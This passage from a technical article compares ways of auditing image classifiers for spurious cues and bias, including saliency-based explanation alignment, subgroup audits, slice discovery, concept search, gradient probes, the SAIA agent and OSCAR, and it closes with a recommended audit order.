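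The proof constructs models that behave differently near the image but get the same score. In a one-pixel example, the baseline value is 0 and the pixel's actual value is 1. Because the pixel is the only feature, completeness makes its score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Output as the pixel goes from 0 to 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Responds near 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
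| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Falls to 0.5 by the halfway point, then rises again | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Stays flat throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose the auditor answers "it responds" with probability p when the score is 1. This answer is correct for the first model, so sensitivity can't exceed p, and wrong for the second, so specificity can't exceed 1 − p. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem. For a picture with many pixels, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity lets the auditor ignore the rest. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a model exists for any score and any behaviour near the image, as long as the baseline isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the image and the network is flexible enough to bend in a few places, as ordinary neural networks are.

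The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. They use no baseline and depend only on how the model behaves right at the image. In the table, the gradients at 1 are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which match the last column. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always give the right answer if the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM either, because its values don't add up to a difference from a baseline, but the proof doesn't show that Grad-CAM is reliable.

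An auditor usually wants to know the effect of a larger change, such as erasing a hospital tag, and gradients can miss it. In the second row of the table, erasing the pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet the gradient is zero. The complete method gives the pixel a score of 1, which matches the change exactly. With many pixels, however, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the scores of individual pixels can still mislead. The theorem is a good reason to distrust Integrated Gradients and SHAP for small changes, but it doesn't show that plain gradients solve the auditor's problem.

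The theorem concerns worst-case models, so it might have little to do with the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first considers random curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases, so the failures aren't confined to rare models.

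For their second reply, they trained ten networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They chose ten pixels in each of 20 images, varied each pixel separately by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether the output changed by an unusually large amount. They then tried to predict this from the pixel's saliency. Predictions based on SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to guessing. On tabular data, such as credit applications, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

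The poor result for gradients on images should worry an auditor, since the theorem doesn't predict it. But the experiment tested single pixels, while auditors examine regions. One pixel among thousands rarely affects a network's output, and its saliency is mostly noise. The saliency of a whole tag could still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but they don't extend the experiment. They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature, as in the last step of an audit.

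### What averaging over many images can repair

The theorem is about a single map, whereas explanation alignment averages thousands. It is easy to find two models that behave differently but have the same map for one image. To mislead an auditor across a whole test set, the maps would have to be wrong in a similar way on a large share of the images. Cardozo and colleagues got nearly perfect results on one dataset with Integrated Gradients, which the theorem covers. They tested whether the model was biased, which is a different question from whether it responded to one pixel, but their result shows that the worst case is not typical.

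Averaging removes errors that vary at random from image to image. The figures from Clark and colleagues show how much this can help. If two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, the share of variation that the difference explains is

d² / (d² + 4)

A share of 3% corresponds to a d of about 0.35. With a difference that small, one map provides almost no evidence, because a biased network's map would have a higher ratio than a balanced network's only about 60% of the time. With 1,000 images for each network, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations, so the difference is about eight standard errors. An auditor could easily detect it if a suitable reference model existed and networks of the same kind didn't vary too much between training runs.

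As with badly drawn masks, averaging doesn't remove errors that skew the result in the same direction for every image, such as the extra saliency attracted by a bright, sharp-edged watermark or by the conspicuous wall behind the dog. Comparing against a reference model cancels much of this error, because both models are given the same images. Without a reference model, a low average can mean either that the model relies on the background or that the background is easy to see.

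### Testing the saliency method before the audit

An auditor can check for some of these errors without suspecting any particular bias. For example, the auditor can score an edge-detection filter against the marked regions as if its output were a saliency map. If the filter hits the region in 50% of the images and the model's maps hit it in 52%, the maps do little better than a filter that uses only the image, and the auditor should try another method before drawing conclusions about the model.

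Another check is to paste a conspicuous but meaningless object, such as a coloured sticker, into the background of a few hundred test images. If the model's answers barely change but its saliency moves to the sticker, the method is prone to false alarms on this model. Unfamiliar objects drew the most saliency in Clark and colleagues' experiment, so the check probably exaggerates the problem for objects that were in the training data.

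Using a second saliency method also helps, because methods often disagree about the same image. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared several on one classifier and found that the regions marked by Grad-CAM and LIME often had an IoU below 0.4. An alignment score that is low with one method may therefore not be low with another. But methods that agree can still be wrong, as all five of Clark and colleagues' methods made the same mistake about the watermark.

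The second method should work on a different principle from the first, particularly if the developer used saliency in training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* added coloured patches, matching backgrounds or an overall colour cast to pictures of clothing, then tried several ways of training networks to use the clothes. Penalising saliency outside the object, or rewarding maps that matched its outline, raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the spurious correlation by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed the object alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Viviano and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between maps and accuracy in X-rays.

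The better-looking maps came mostly from gradient-based methods, which are similar to the one used in training. Maps from methods such as occlusion, which cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, improved less, and less consistently. If a model scores well with gradients and badly with occlusion, its training may have changed the maps more than its decisions.

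## How the method compares with subgroup audits and other bias searches

A subgroup audit avoids the problems with saliency maps because it uses only the model's answers, but somebody has to choose the groups. Several newer methods search for groups or suspect features automatically, without requiring anyone to name a bias or mark a region.

### The subgroup audit, step by step

1. Name a variable, such as glasses, and define its values.
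2. Label every test image for it.
3. Combine the variable with the correct answer to form cells, such as smiling people with glasses. Count the images in each cell and collect more where there are too few.
4. Calculate the error rate in each cell, with its standard error, and compare the cells.

This is not difficult for one variable, but the work grows quickly with more. CelebA has 40 yes/no labels for each portrait, including smiling. To check a smile classifier against each of the other 39 attributes, an auditor needs four cells per attribute, or 156 in all. Checking single attributes may not be enough, since Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates for a combination, darker-skinned women. The 39 attributes form 741 pairs, and each pair makes eight cells with the smile label, for a total of 5,928 cells. For groups of three, the total is 146,224.

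CelebA comes with attribute labels, but most collections have few or none. If a person needs three seconds to judge one attribute in one portrait, labeling a test set of 20,000 portraits takes about 17 hours per attribute, or 650 hours for all 39. If drawing a box around the mouth takes ten seconds, marking the same portraits for explanation alignment takes 56 hours, slightly longer than labeling three attributes. The boxes don't need to be redrawn if someone later wants to check a fortieth attribute.

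Some subgroups contain few images even when people label every image carefully. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, the 2026 paper on finding biased internal features, reports that CelebA's test split has 9,767 women without blond hair but only 180 blond men. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the women and 3.7 for the men. If one in ten of the blond men wears glasses, the subgroup of blond men with glasses has only 18 images, and the standard error rises to 12 points. Achara and colleagues had the same problem in training, where they wanted 2,500 blond men for their balanced model but could find only 1,374.

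Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Comparing people with and without each of the 39 attributes, separately for smiling and unsmiling faces, takes 78 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would look significant even if the model treated everyone alike. A stricter threshold prevents this but makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* points out that methods based on group performance largely don't apply when people can't easily identify the relevant features. For example, people can't sort X-rays into groups by a texture that only the model detects.

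### Categories fixed by law

For some uses, the law specifies which variables a bias audit examines. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have a recent independent bias audit of certain automated tools before using them in hiring or promotion. The city's rules fix the categories as sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

A group's impact ratio is the share of that group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

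This is narrower than the audit described above. It measures who gets selected, not how often the tool is wrong about them, so a tool could reject many suitable women and equally many suitable men and still have a ratio of 1. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age, disability or whether someone wears glasses. *ViG-Bias* gives the example of a face recognition system that fails on people with glasses because few of them were in its training set, a cause that an audit by standard demographic categories could miss.

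### Where the subgroup audit is stronger

A subgroup audit measures harm in the terms that matter to the people affected. An accuracy of 15% in one group means the model is wrong about 85 of every 100 people in that group, whereas an alignment score of zero doesn't show how many people the model is wrong about.

The audit also needs no access to the model's internals, which is why outsiders could test commercial face classifiers. It doesn't depend on where the cue is in the image, either. In the X-ray experiments by Achara and colleagues, comparing accuracy by sex and diagnosis exposed the bias even though the cues to sex were probably spread over much of the image.

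A subgroup audit can find a gap in accuracy without showing what causes it. One group's photographs may be darker, or its disease may be harder to see. But when the variable is known and the labels exist, an audit measures the harm more directly than any other method in this section.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery tries to find sets of images that have something in common, called slices, on which the model does badly. The auditor supplies test images, their correct labels and the model's predictions, but no group labels.

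Domino (2022) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. Domino combines these lists with the correct labels and the predictions of the model being audited, then fits a statistical model that groups images that look alike and share the same kind of error. One group might be huskies in snow that the audited model labels "wolf". Because CLIP also turns text into comparable lists, Domino can propose a phrase that describes each group.

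FACTS (2023) makes a classifier's bias worse before it looks for slices. It trains a version of the classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes the network towards a simple rule. When the spurious cue provides the simplest rule, the network relies on it more, and its errors separate more cleanly into groups.

Bias-to-Text (2023) works with words. It writes captions for the images, collects keywords from the captions of misclassified ones, and gives each keyword a score:

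score = similarity to misclassified images − similarity to correctly classified images

If "snow" has an average similarity of 0.27 to the huskies the model gets wrong and 0.21 to those it gets right, its score is the difference, 0.06. "Fur" might have an average similarity of 0.25 to both groups, which would give it a score of zero.

*ViG-Bias* adds saliency maps to all three. It computes a Grad-CAM map for each image, blanks out the parts where the map is weak, and passes the rest to the original method. Much like explanation alignment, it assumes that a biased model's maps tend to highlight the spurious feature, but nobody has to mark a region.

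The table gives Precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Waterbirds and CelebA each have one spurious correlation, with the background in Waterbirds and with sex in CelebA. In NICO++, each object class has its own typical scene, and the NICO++ columns show three strengths of that correlation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75) | NICO++ (90) | NICO++ (95) |
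|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Domino with saliency | 92% | 90% | 25% | 24% | 25.4% |
| Bias-to-Text | 92% | 64% | – | – | – |
| Bias-to-Text with saliency | 97% | 70% | – | – | – |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| FACTS with saliency | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |

Adding saliency maps raised scores by at most six percentage points. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since the researchers adjusted the saliency cut-off for each dataset and the original methods have no such setting. On CelebA, though, the version with saliency beat the original at almost every cut-off they tried. The choice of method matters far more than the maps. On NICO++, FACTS without saliency scored more than twice as high as Domino with it.

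Precision@10 also makes these methods look more useful for audits than they are. It requires a known slice, so it measures how well a method recovers a bias that the experimenters could already name. It doesn't measure what the method would return for an unbiased model, or whether a person would recognise the problem from ten pictures.

The main weakness of slice discovery is that it depends on errors. If every wolf in a collection stood in snow and no husky did, a model that detected only snow would make no mistakes on a random test split, so slice discovery would have no errors to group. The model's alignment score would still be close to zero. Explanation alignment can therefore find suspicious evidence behind correct answers, which slice discovery largely ignores. Both methods have trouble with cues that have no specific location in the image. *ViG-Bias* acknowledges that its method won't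 detect shifts in overall brightness caused by noise or a different scanner. Domino without saliency might detect them if CLIP represents the difference.

### Searching the training data for concepts

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for biases in the data rather than in the model's errors. It takes a collection of images with class labels and lists the things that appear unusually often with each class.

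It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the list of numbers CLIP produces for each image patch into a much longer list, mostly zeros. Training encourages each number in the longer list to stand for one recognisable concept, such as sand or a turtle's shell. GPT-4o then writes a short name for each concept to help human readers, but the names don't affect the results.

Next, the method has to decide which concepts belong to the class and which merely accompany it. It uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the class name, first whole, then with the concept hidden, then with only the concept visible:

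- necessity = match for the whole picture / match with the concept hidden
- sufficiency = match with only the concept visible / match for the whole picture

It averages each ratio over the images of the class, then averages the two results. Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 with the shell hidden and to 0.24 with only the shell visible. Necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and sufficiency is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8, so the shell scores 1.15. If the match is 0.29 with the sand hidden and 0.15 with only the sand visible, the sand scores about 0.77. Concepts that score well above the class average count as part of the object. Any other concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above that of the remaining concepts.

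In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Choi and Lim's method also found necklaces that often appear on mannequins, and ice rinks associated with New York City. Its Precision@10 on NICO++ was 73% to 74%, compared with 66.7% for the best result in the table above. But these results aren't directly comparable, because the slice discovery methods analyse a trained classifier, while Choi and Lim search the training data and then retrieve test images with the concepts they found. Their figures for the older methods are identical to those in *ViG-Bias*, so they probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods.

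The search doesn't involve the audited model, so it lists cues that a model could use but may not. For example, a model trained on photos of turtles on beaches may have learned to recognise shells instead. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images into four groups, according to whether the object's own concepts and the bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. It was higher when the object's concepts were strong and the bias concepts weak than in the reverse case, which suggests that these models depend more on objects than on their surroundings. This comparison is a rough subgroup audit that needs no labels for the surroundings, but a small or partly hidden object is also harder to recognise regardless of bias.

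The method's reliance on CLIP is a more serious weakness. If CLIP recognises a profession by its usual workplace, hiding the workplace will reduce the match, and the method may classify the workplace as part of the object. Using the method on medical images requires a different network or new training, because CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures.

### Asking people about features instead of regions

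In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) have people decide which features belong to a class. They selected the five features that contributed most to each ImageNet class in a network whose internal features are unusually easy to interpret. For each feature, people saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and judged whether it was part of the object or spurious. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes. The same flower-detecting feature is proper evidence for a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly.

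The researchers then ranked each class's images by how strongly the spurious features appeared and compared accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. All 89 models they tested did worse overall on images with weak spurious features. Each class's gap was also similar across models, which suggests that the training data matters more than the type of network. A different type of network is therefore unlikely to provide an unbiased reference model.

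In a few classes, the models were less accurate when the spurious cue was present, because the cue was linked even more strongly to another class. An auditor who expects a spurious cue to always raise accuracy would misread these classes.

Hair colour classification in CelebA is a standard test of bias by sex, but the method pointed to a possible racial bias that most researchers hadn't looked for. Wang and colleagues found features for blond and brown hair that focused on the face, and the people in the images that most activated each feature appeared to be of the same race. They expected a model with these features to fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. CelebA has a label for pale skin but none for race, so checking all 39 of its other attributes wouldn't have tested this directly.

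People have much less to do here than in explanation alignment, since they judge five features per class instead of marking a region in every image. But they judge the features after seeing what the network uses, and it is easy to justify a cue you have already been shown. Explanation alignment avoids this problem because people mark the regions in advance.

### Probing the model's mistakes with gradients

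*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* searches inside the audited model. It needs class labels, access to the model's internal activations, and enough misclassified images.

1. For each class, cut the images that the model assigns to it into patches and break their activations down into about ten concepts. A concept can be present or absent in an image but never negative.
2. For each misclassified image, use the gradient to find how the activations would have to change to correct the answer.
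3. Record which concepts this change adds or removes.

Suppose the wolf classifier uses both muzzles and snow. A wolf on grass that it labels "husky" already has a wolf's muzzle, so the correction tends to add snow. For a husky in snow that it labels "wolf", the correction tends to remove snow. A concept that corrections tend to add in one kind of mistake and remove in the other is a likely bias.

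Each concept's score is the average of the increase in the share of missed wolves where the concept is active and the decrease in the share of false wolves where it is active. If snow is active in 6 of 40 missed wolves before the correction and 34 after it, the increase is 0.70. If snow is active in 45 of 50 false wolves before and 15 after, the decrease is 0.60. The score is then 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

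Removing the flagged concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts left it at 43.7%. This is good evidence that the method found what the model was relying on. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but removing random concepts gave 45.4% with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the 10.4-point gain is much less convincing than its size suggests.

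The concepts the method flagged in CelebA were only weakly related to sex and mostly responded to the shape and length of the hair. The researchers suggest that the visual signs of sex are spread over too much of the face for one patch to capture, while hair length partly indicates sex. An audit by sex would have found the accuracy gap without revealing that hair length might contribute to it. If the model makes few mistakes, the method has little data to use, so the researchers recommend testing the model on deliberately difficult images.

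### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

An auditor can also delegate the whole investigation to an AI agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built around the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The user gives SAIA the name of an object, such as "vase", and access to a vision model's scores. SAIA can look up the highest-scoring images, generate new images and edit existing ones.

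SAIA proposes an attribute that might affect a model's scores, such as flowers in a vase, and runs experiments until it reaches a conclusion. It then tests the conclusion on newly generated images that all contain the object, some with the attribute and some without. If the scores for the two sets are too close, it reviews the failure and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. SAIA outputs its conclusion as a plain English sentence, along with images that test it.

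Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, including reliance on colour, background and the age or sex of a person in the picture. For strong reliances, a language model asked which of two descriptions was closer to the truth chose SAIA's over those of three simpler systems 59% to 62% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference.

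The models in this benchmark are also easier to investigate than real ones. Each combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the score if the attribute is missing, rather than learning a bias from training data. Its reliance on the attribute is therefore exact and easy to describe. Every model has a bias of this kind, so the benchmark can't show what SAIA would report about a model without one.

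Ten further models each relied on two attributes. Five of them required both together, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of these. It did so in only one of the five models for which either attribute was enough. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops once it has found one explanation. This matters for an audit because a biased model could very plausibly accept either of two features, such as a muzzle or snow.

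SAIA also did worse when the planted reliance went against stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. A language model tends to propose biases that fit familiar patterns, so it is most likely to miss the least suspected ones. Much stronger language models are now available and would probably do better, but they can favor the same patterns.

On two widely used models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks could be dangerous in a car, since people also cross elsewhere. SAIA reports only what a model relies on, and Li and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether that is acceptable. The method is also limited by the quality of its image generator, perhaps severely for rare subjects such as unusual X-rays.

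### OSCAR, which needs a named attribute

A method can use saliency maps and still need the auditor to name the suspected bias in advance. OSCAR, the 2025 method from Achara and colleagues, ranks image regions by saliency for the audited model, a balanced reference model and a classifier of a named attribute such as sex. It then measures how similar the audited model's ranking is to the attribute classifier's after accounting for the reference model's ranking.

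The measure is a partial correlation. If r₁ is the correlation between the audited model and the sex classifier, r₂ that between the audited and reference models, and r₃ that between the sex classifier and the reference model, then

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Suppose the audited model has a correlation of 0.4 with the sex classifier, and the two have correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 with the reference model. The partial correlation between the audited model and the sex classifier, controlling for the reference model, is then zero. They resemble each other only because both resemble the reference model, perhaps because all three look at the middle of the face. If the correlations are instead 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.79, and something other than the reference model must explain the resemblance.

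In models trained on strongly biased data, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. It fell as the researchers added training images that broke the link with sex, and it became negative for portraits and approached zero for X-rays. OSCAR can therefore detect a cue spread across the whole X-ray, which explanation alignment would probably miss. OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned, with the same part of the body or face in the same region of each.

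The 2026 successor by Achara and colleagues makes the comparison image by image and groups images with similar patterns. To check its maps, the researchers hid the eighth of each image that contributed most to the task or to the shortcut. For a transformer trained on Waterbirds, hiding the task regions lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, while hiding the shortcut regions raised it by 1.1. But hiding the shortcut regions barely changed the gap between the best and worst groups, so the model could probably get the same information from the rest of the background.

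Changing the model's internal features worked better. The researchers strengthened the task regions once, then repeatedly weakened the shortcut regions. This narrowed the gap for the transformers by 6.5 to 20.3 points on the five datasets. The smallest reductions were for tissue and skin images, where the attribute was the hospital or collection that an image came from. The source can affect colour and texture throughout an image, so its influence is hard to suppress by region.

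Subgroup audits and OSCAR both need labels for the attribute. Anyone who has those labels can run a subgroup audit first, then use OSCAR to find where in the image a gap might come from.

### A comparison nobody has made

No study seems to have run explanation alignment and these other searches on the same models. Bang and colleagues compared explanation alignment only with a subgroup audit, for a bias they had planted. *ViG-Bias* comes close. It measures the overlap between saliency maps and facial regions, then runs slice discovery on the same hair-colour task, but it uses the overlap to justify adding saliency maps rather than as a separate method to compare with slice discovery.

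The outputs are hard to compare, since one method returns a score for the whole model and another returns groups of images. One solution would be to rank each class's images by how much of the saliency falls outside the marked region, and check whether the top ten contain the planted cue. That would give explanation alignment its own Precision@10. The result would need to be corrected for chance, because if 95% of a class's images contain the cue, ten images picked at random would score about 95%. The test would also need to include unbiased models, to measure each method's false-alarm rate.

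Until somebody does this, the choice has to rest on what each method needs and what it can miss.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Labels needed | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup audit | The suspect variable | Class and group | Which groups get worse results, and by how much | Variables that nobody named | Labelling and filling small groups |
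| Explanation alignment | Which part of the input should matter | A marked region for each image, and class for accuracy | Models whose main evidence lies elsewhere | Cues inside the region, in the whole image or in few images | Marking, and training reference models |
| Slice discovery | Nothing about the bias | Class | Similar images with similar errors | Biases that cause no errors in the test set | Reading and judging the slices |
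| Concept search in the data | Nothing about the bias | Class | Cues that a model could learn | Whether the audited model uses them | Training the autoencoder once |
| Ranking by spurious features | What belongs to each class | Class, and a verdict on a few features per class | Cues linked to a class, and images without them | Cues outside the chosen features | Human judgments |
| Gradient probes | Nothing about the bias | Class | Internal features that drive mistakes | Cues spread over the image, and models with few mistakes | Access to the model's internals |
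| Hypothesis-testing agent | The object to investigate | None | A description of a reliance, with test images | A second cue, and cues it doesn't think of or can't draw | Generating images and running the model on them |
| OSCAR and its successor | The sensitive attribute | Class and attribute | Where in the image the attribute matters | Attributes that nobody named | Training two more models |

### A sensible order

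The methods fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. For most image classifiers, the following order puts low-effort tests early and keeps later results from influencing the human marks.

1. **Write down what should matter and mark the regions.** This comes first because anyone who has seen a list of suspected cues may draw the regions around them.
2. **Run a subgroup audit on the variables that the law requires and any others with existing labels.** It costs little at this point, and a large gap for a protected group may be reason enough to stop using the model.
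3. **Score explanation alignment and run slice discovery on the same test set.** Alignment can expose correct answers that rest on the wrong evidence, and slice discovery groups the mistakes. If snow appears both in the misclassified huskies and under the saliency of correctly classified wolves, the case against it is much stronger than either result alone.
4. **Search the training data for concepts, if it is available.** This helps to put a name to whatever the previous step found. It can also suggest cues inside the marked region, such as the colour of an apple, which alignment can't detect.
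5. **Test each suspect by changing it.** An agent can generate and edit many more pictures than a person can, but a person should add suspects of their own, because the agent may stop at its first good explanation.
6. **Label the confirmed features and run the subgroup audit again.** The list of variables is now short, so the auditor can afford to fill the small groups. If the cue is hard to locate, this is also the time to use OSCAR.

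Achara and colleagues similarly propose using slice discovery to suggest candidate attributes, which their own method then examines one by one. An auditor without training data or access to the model's internals can still do the first two steps, slice discovery in its original form, and the last two steps apart from OSCAR. The auditor can also use explanation alignment if occlusion is the saliency method.
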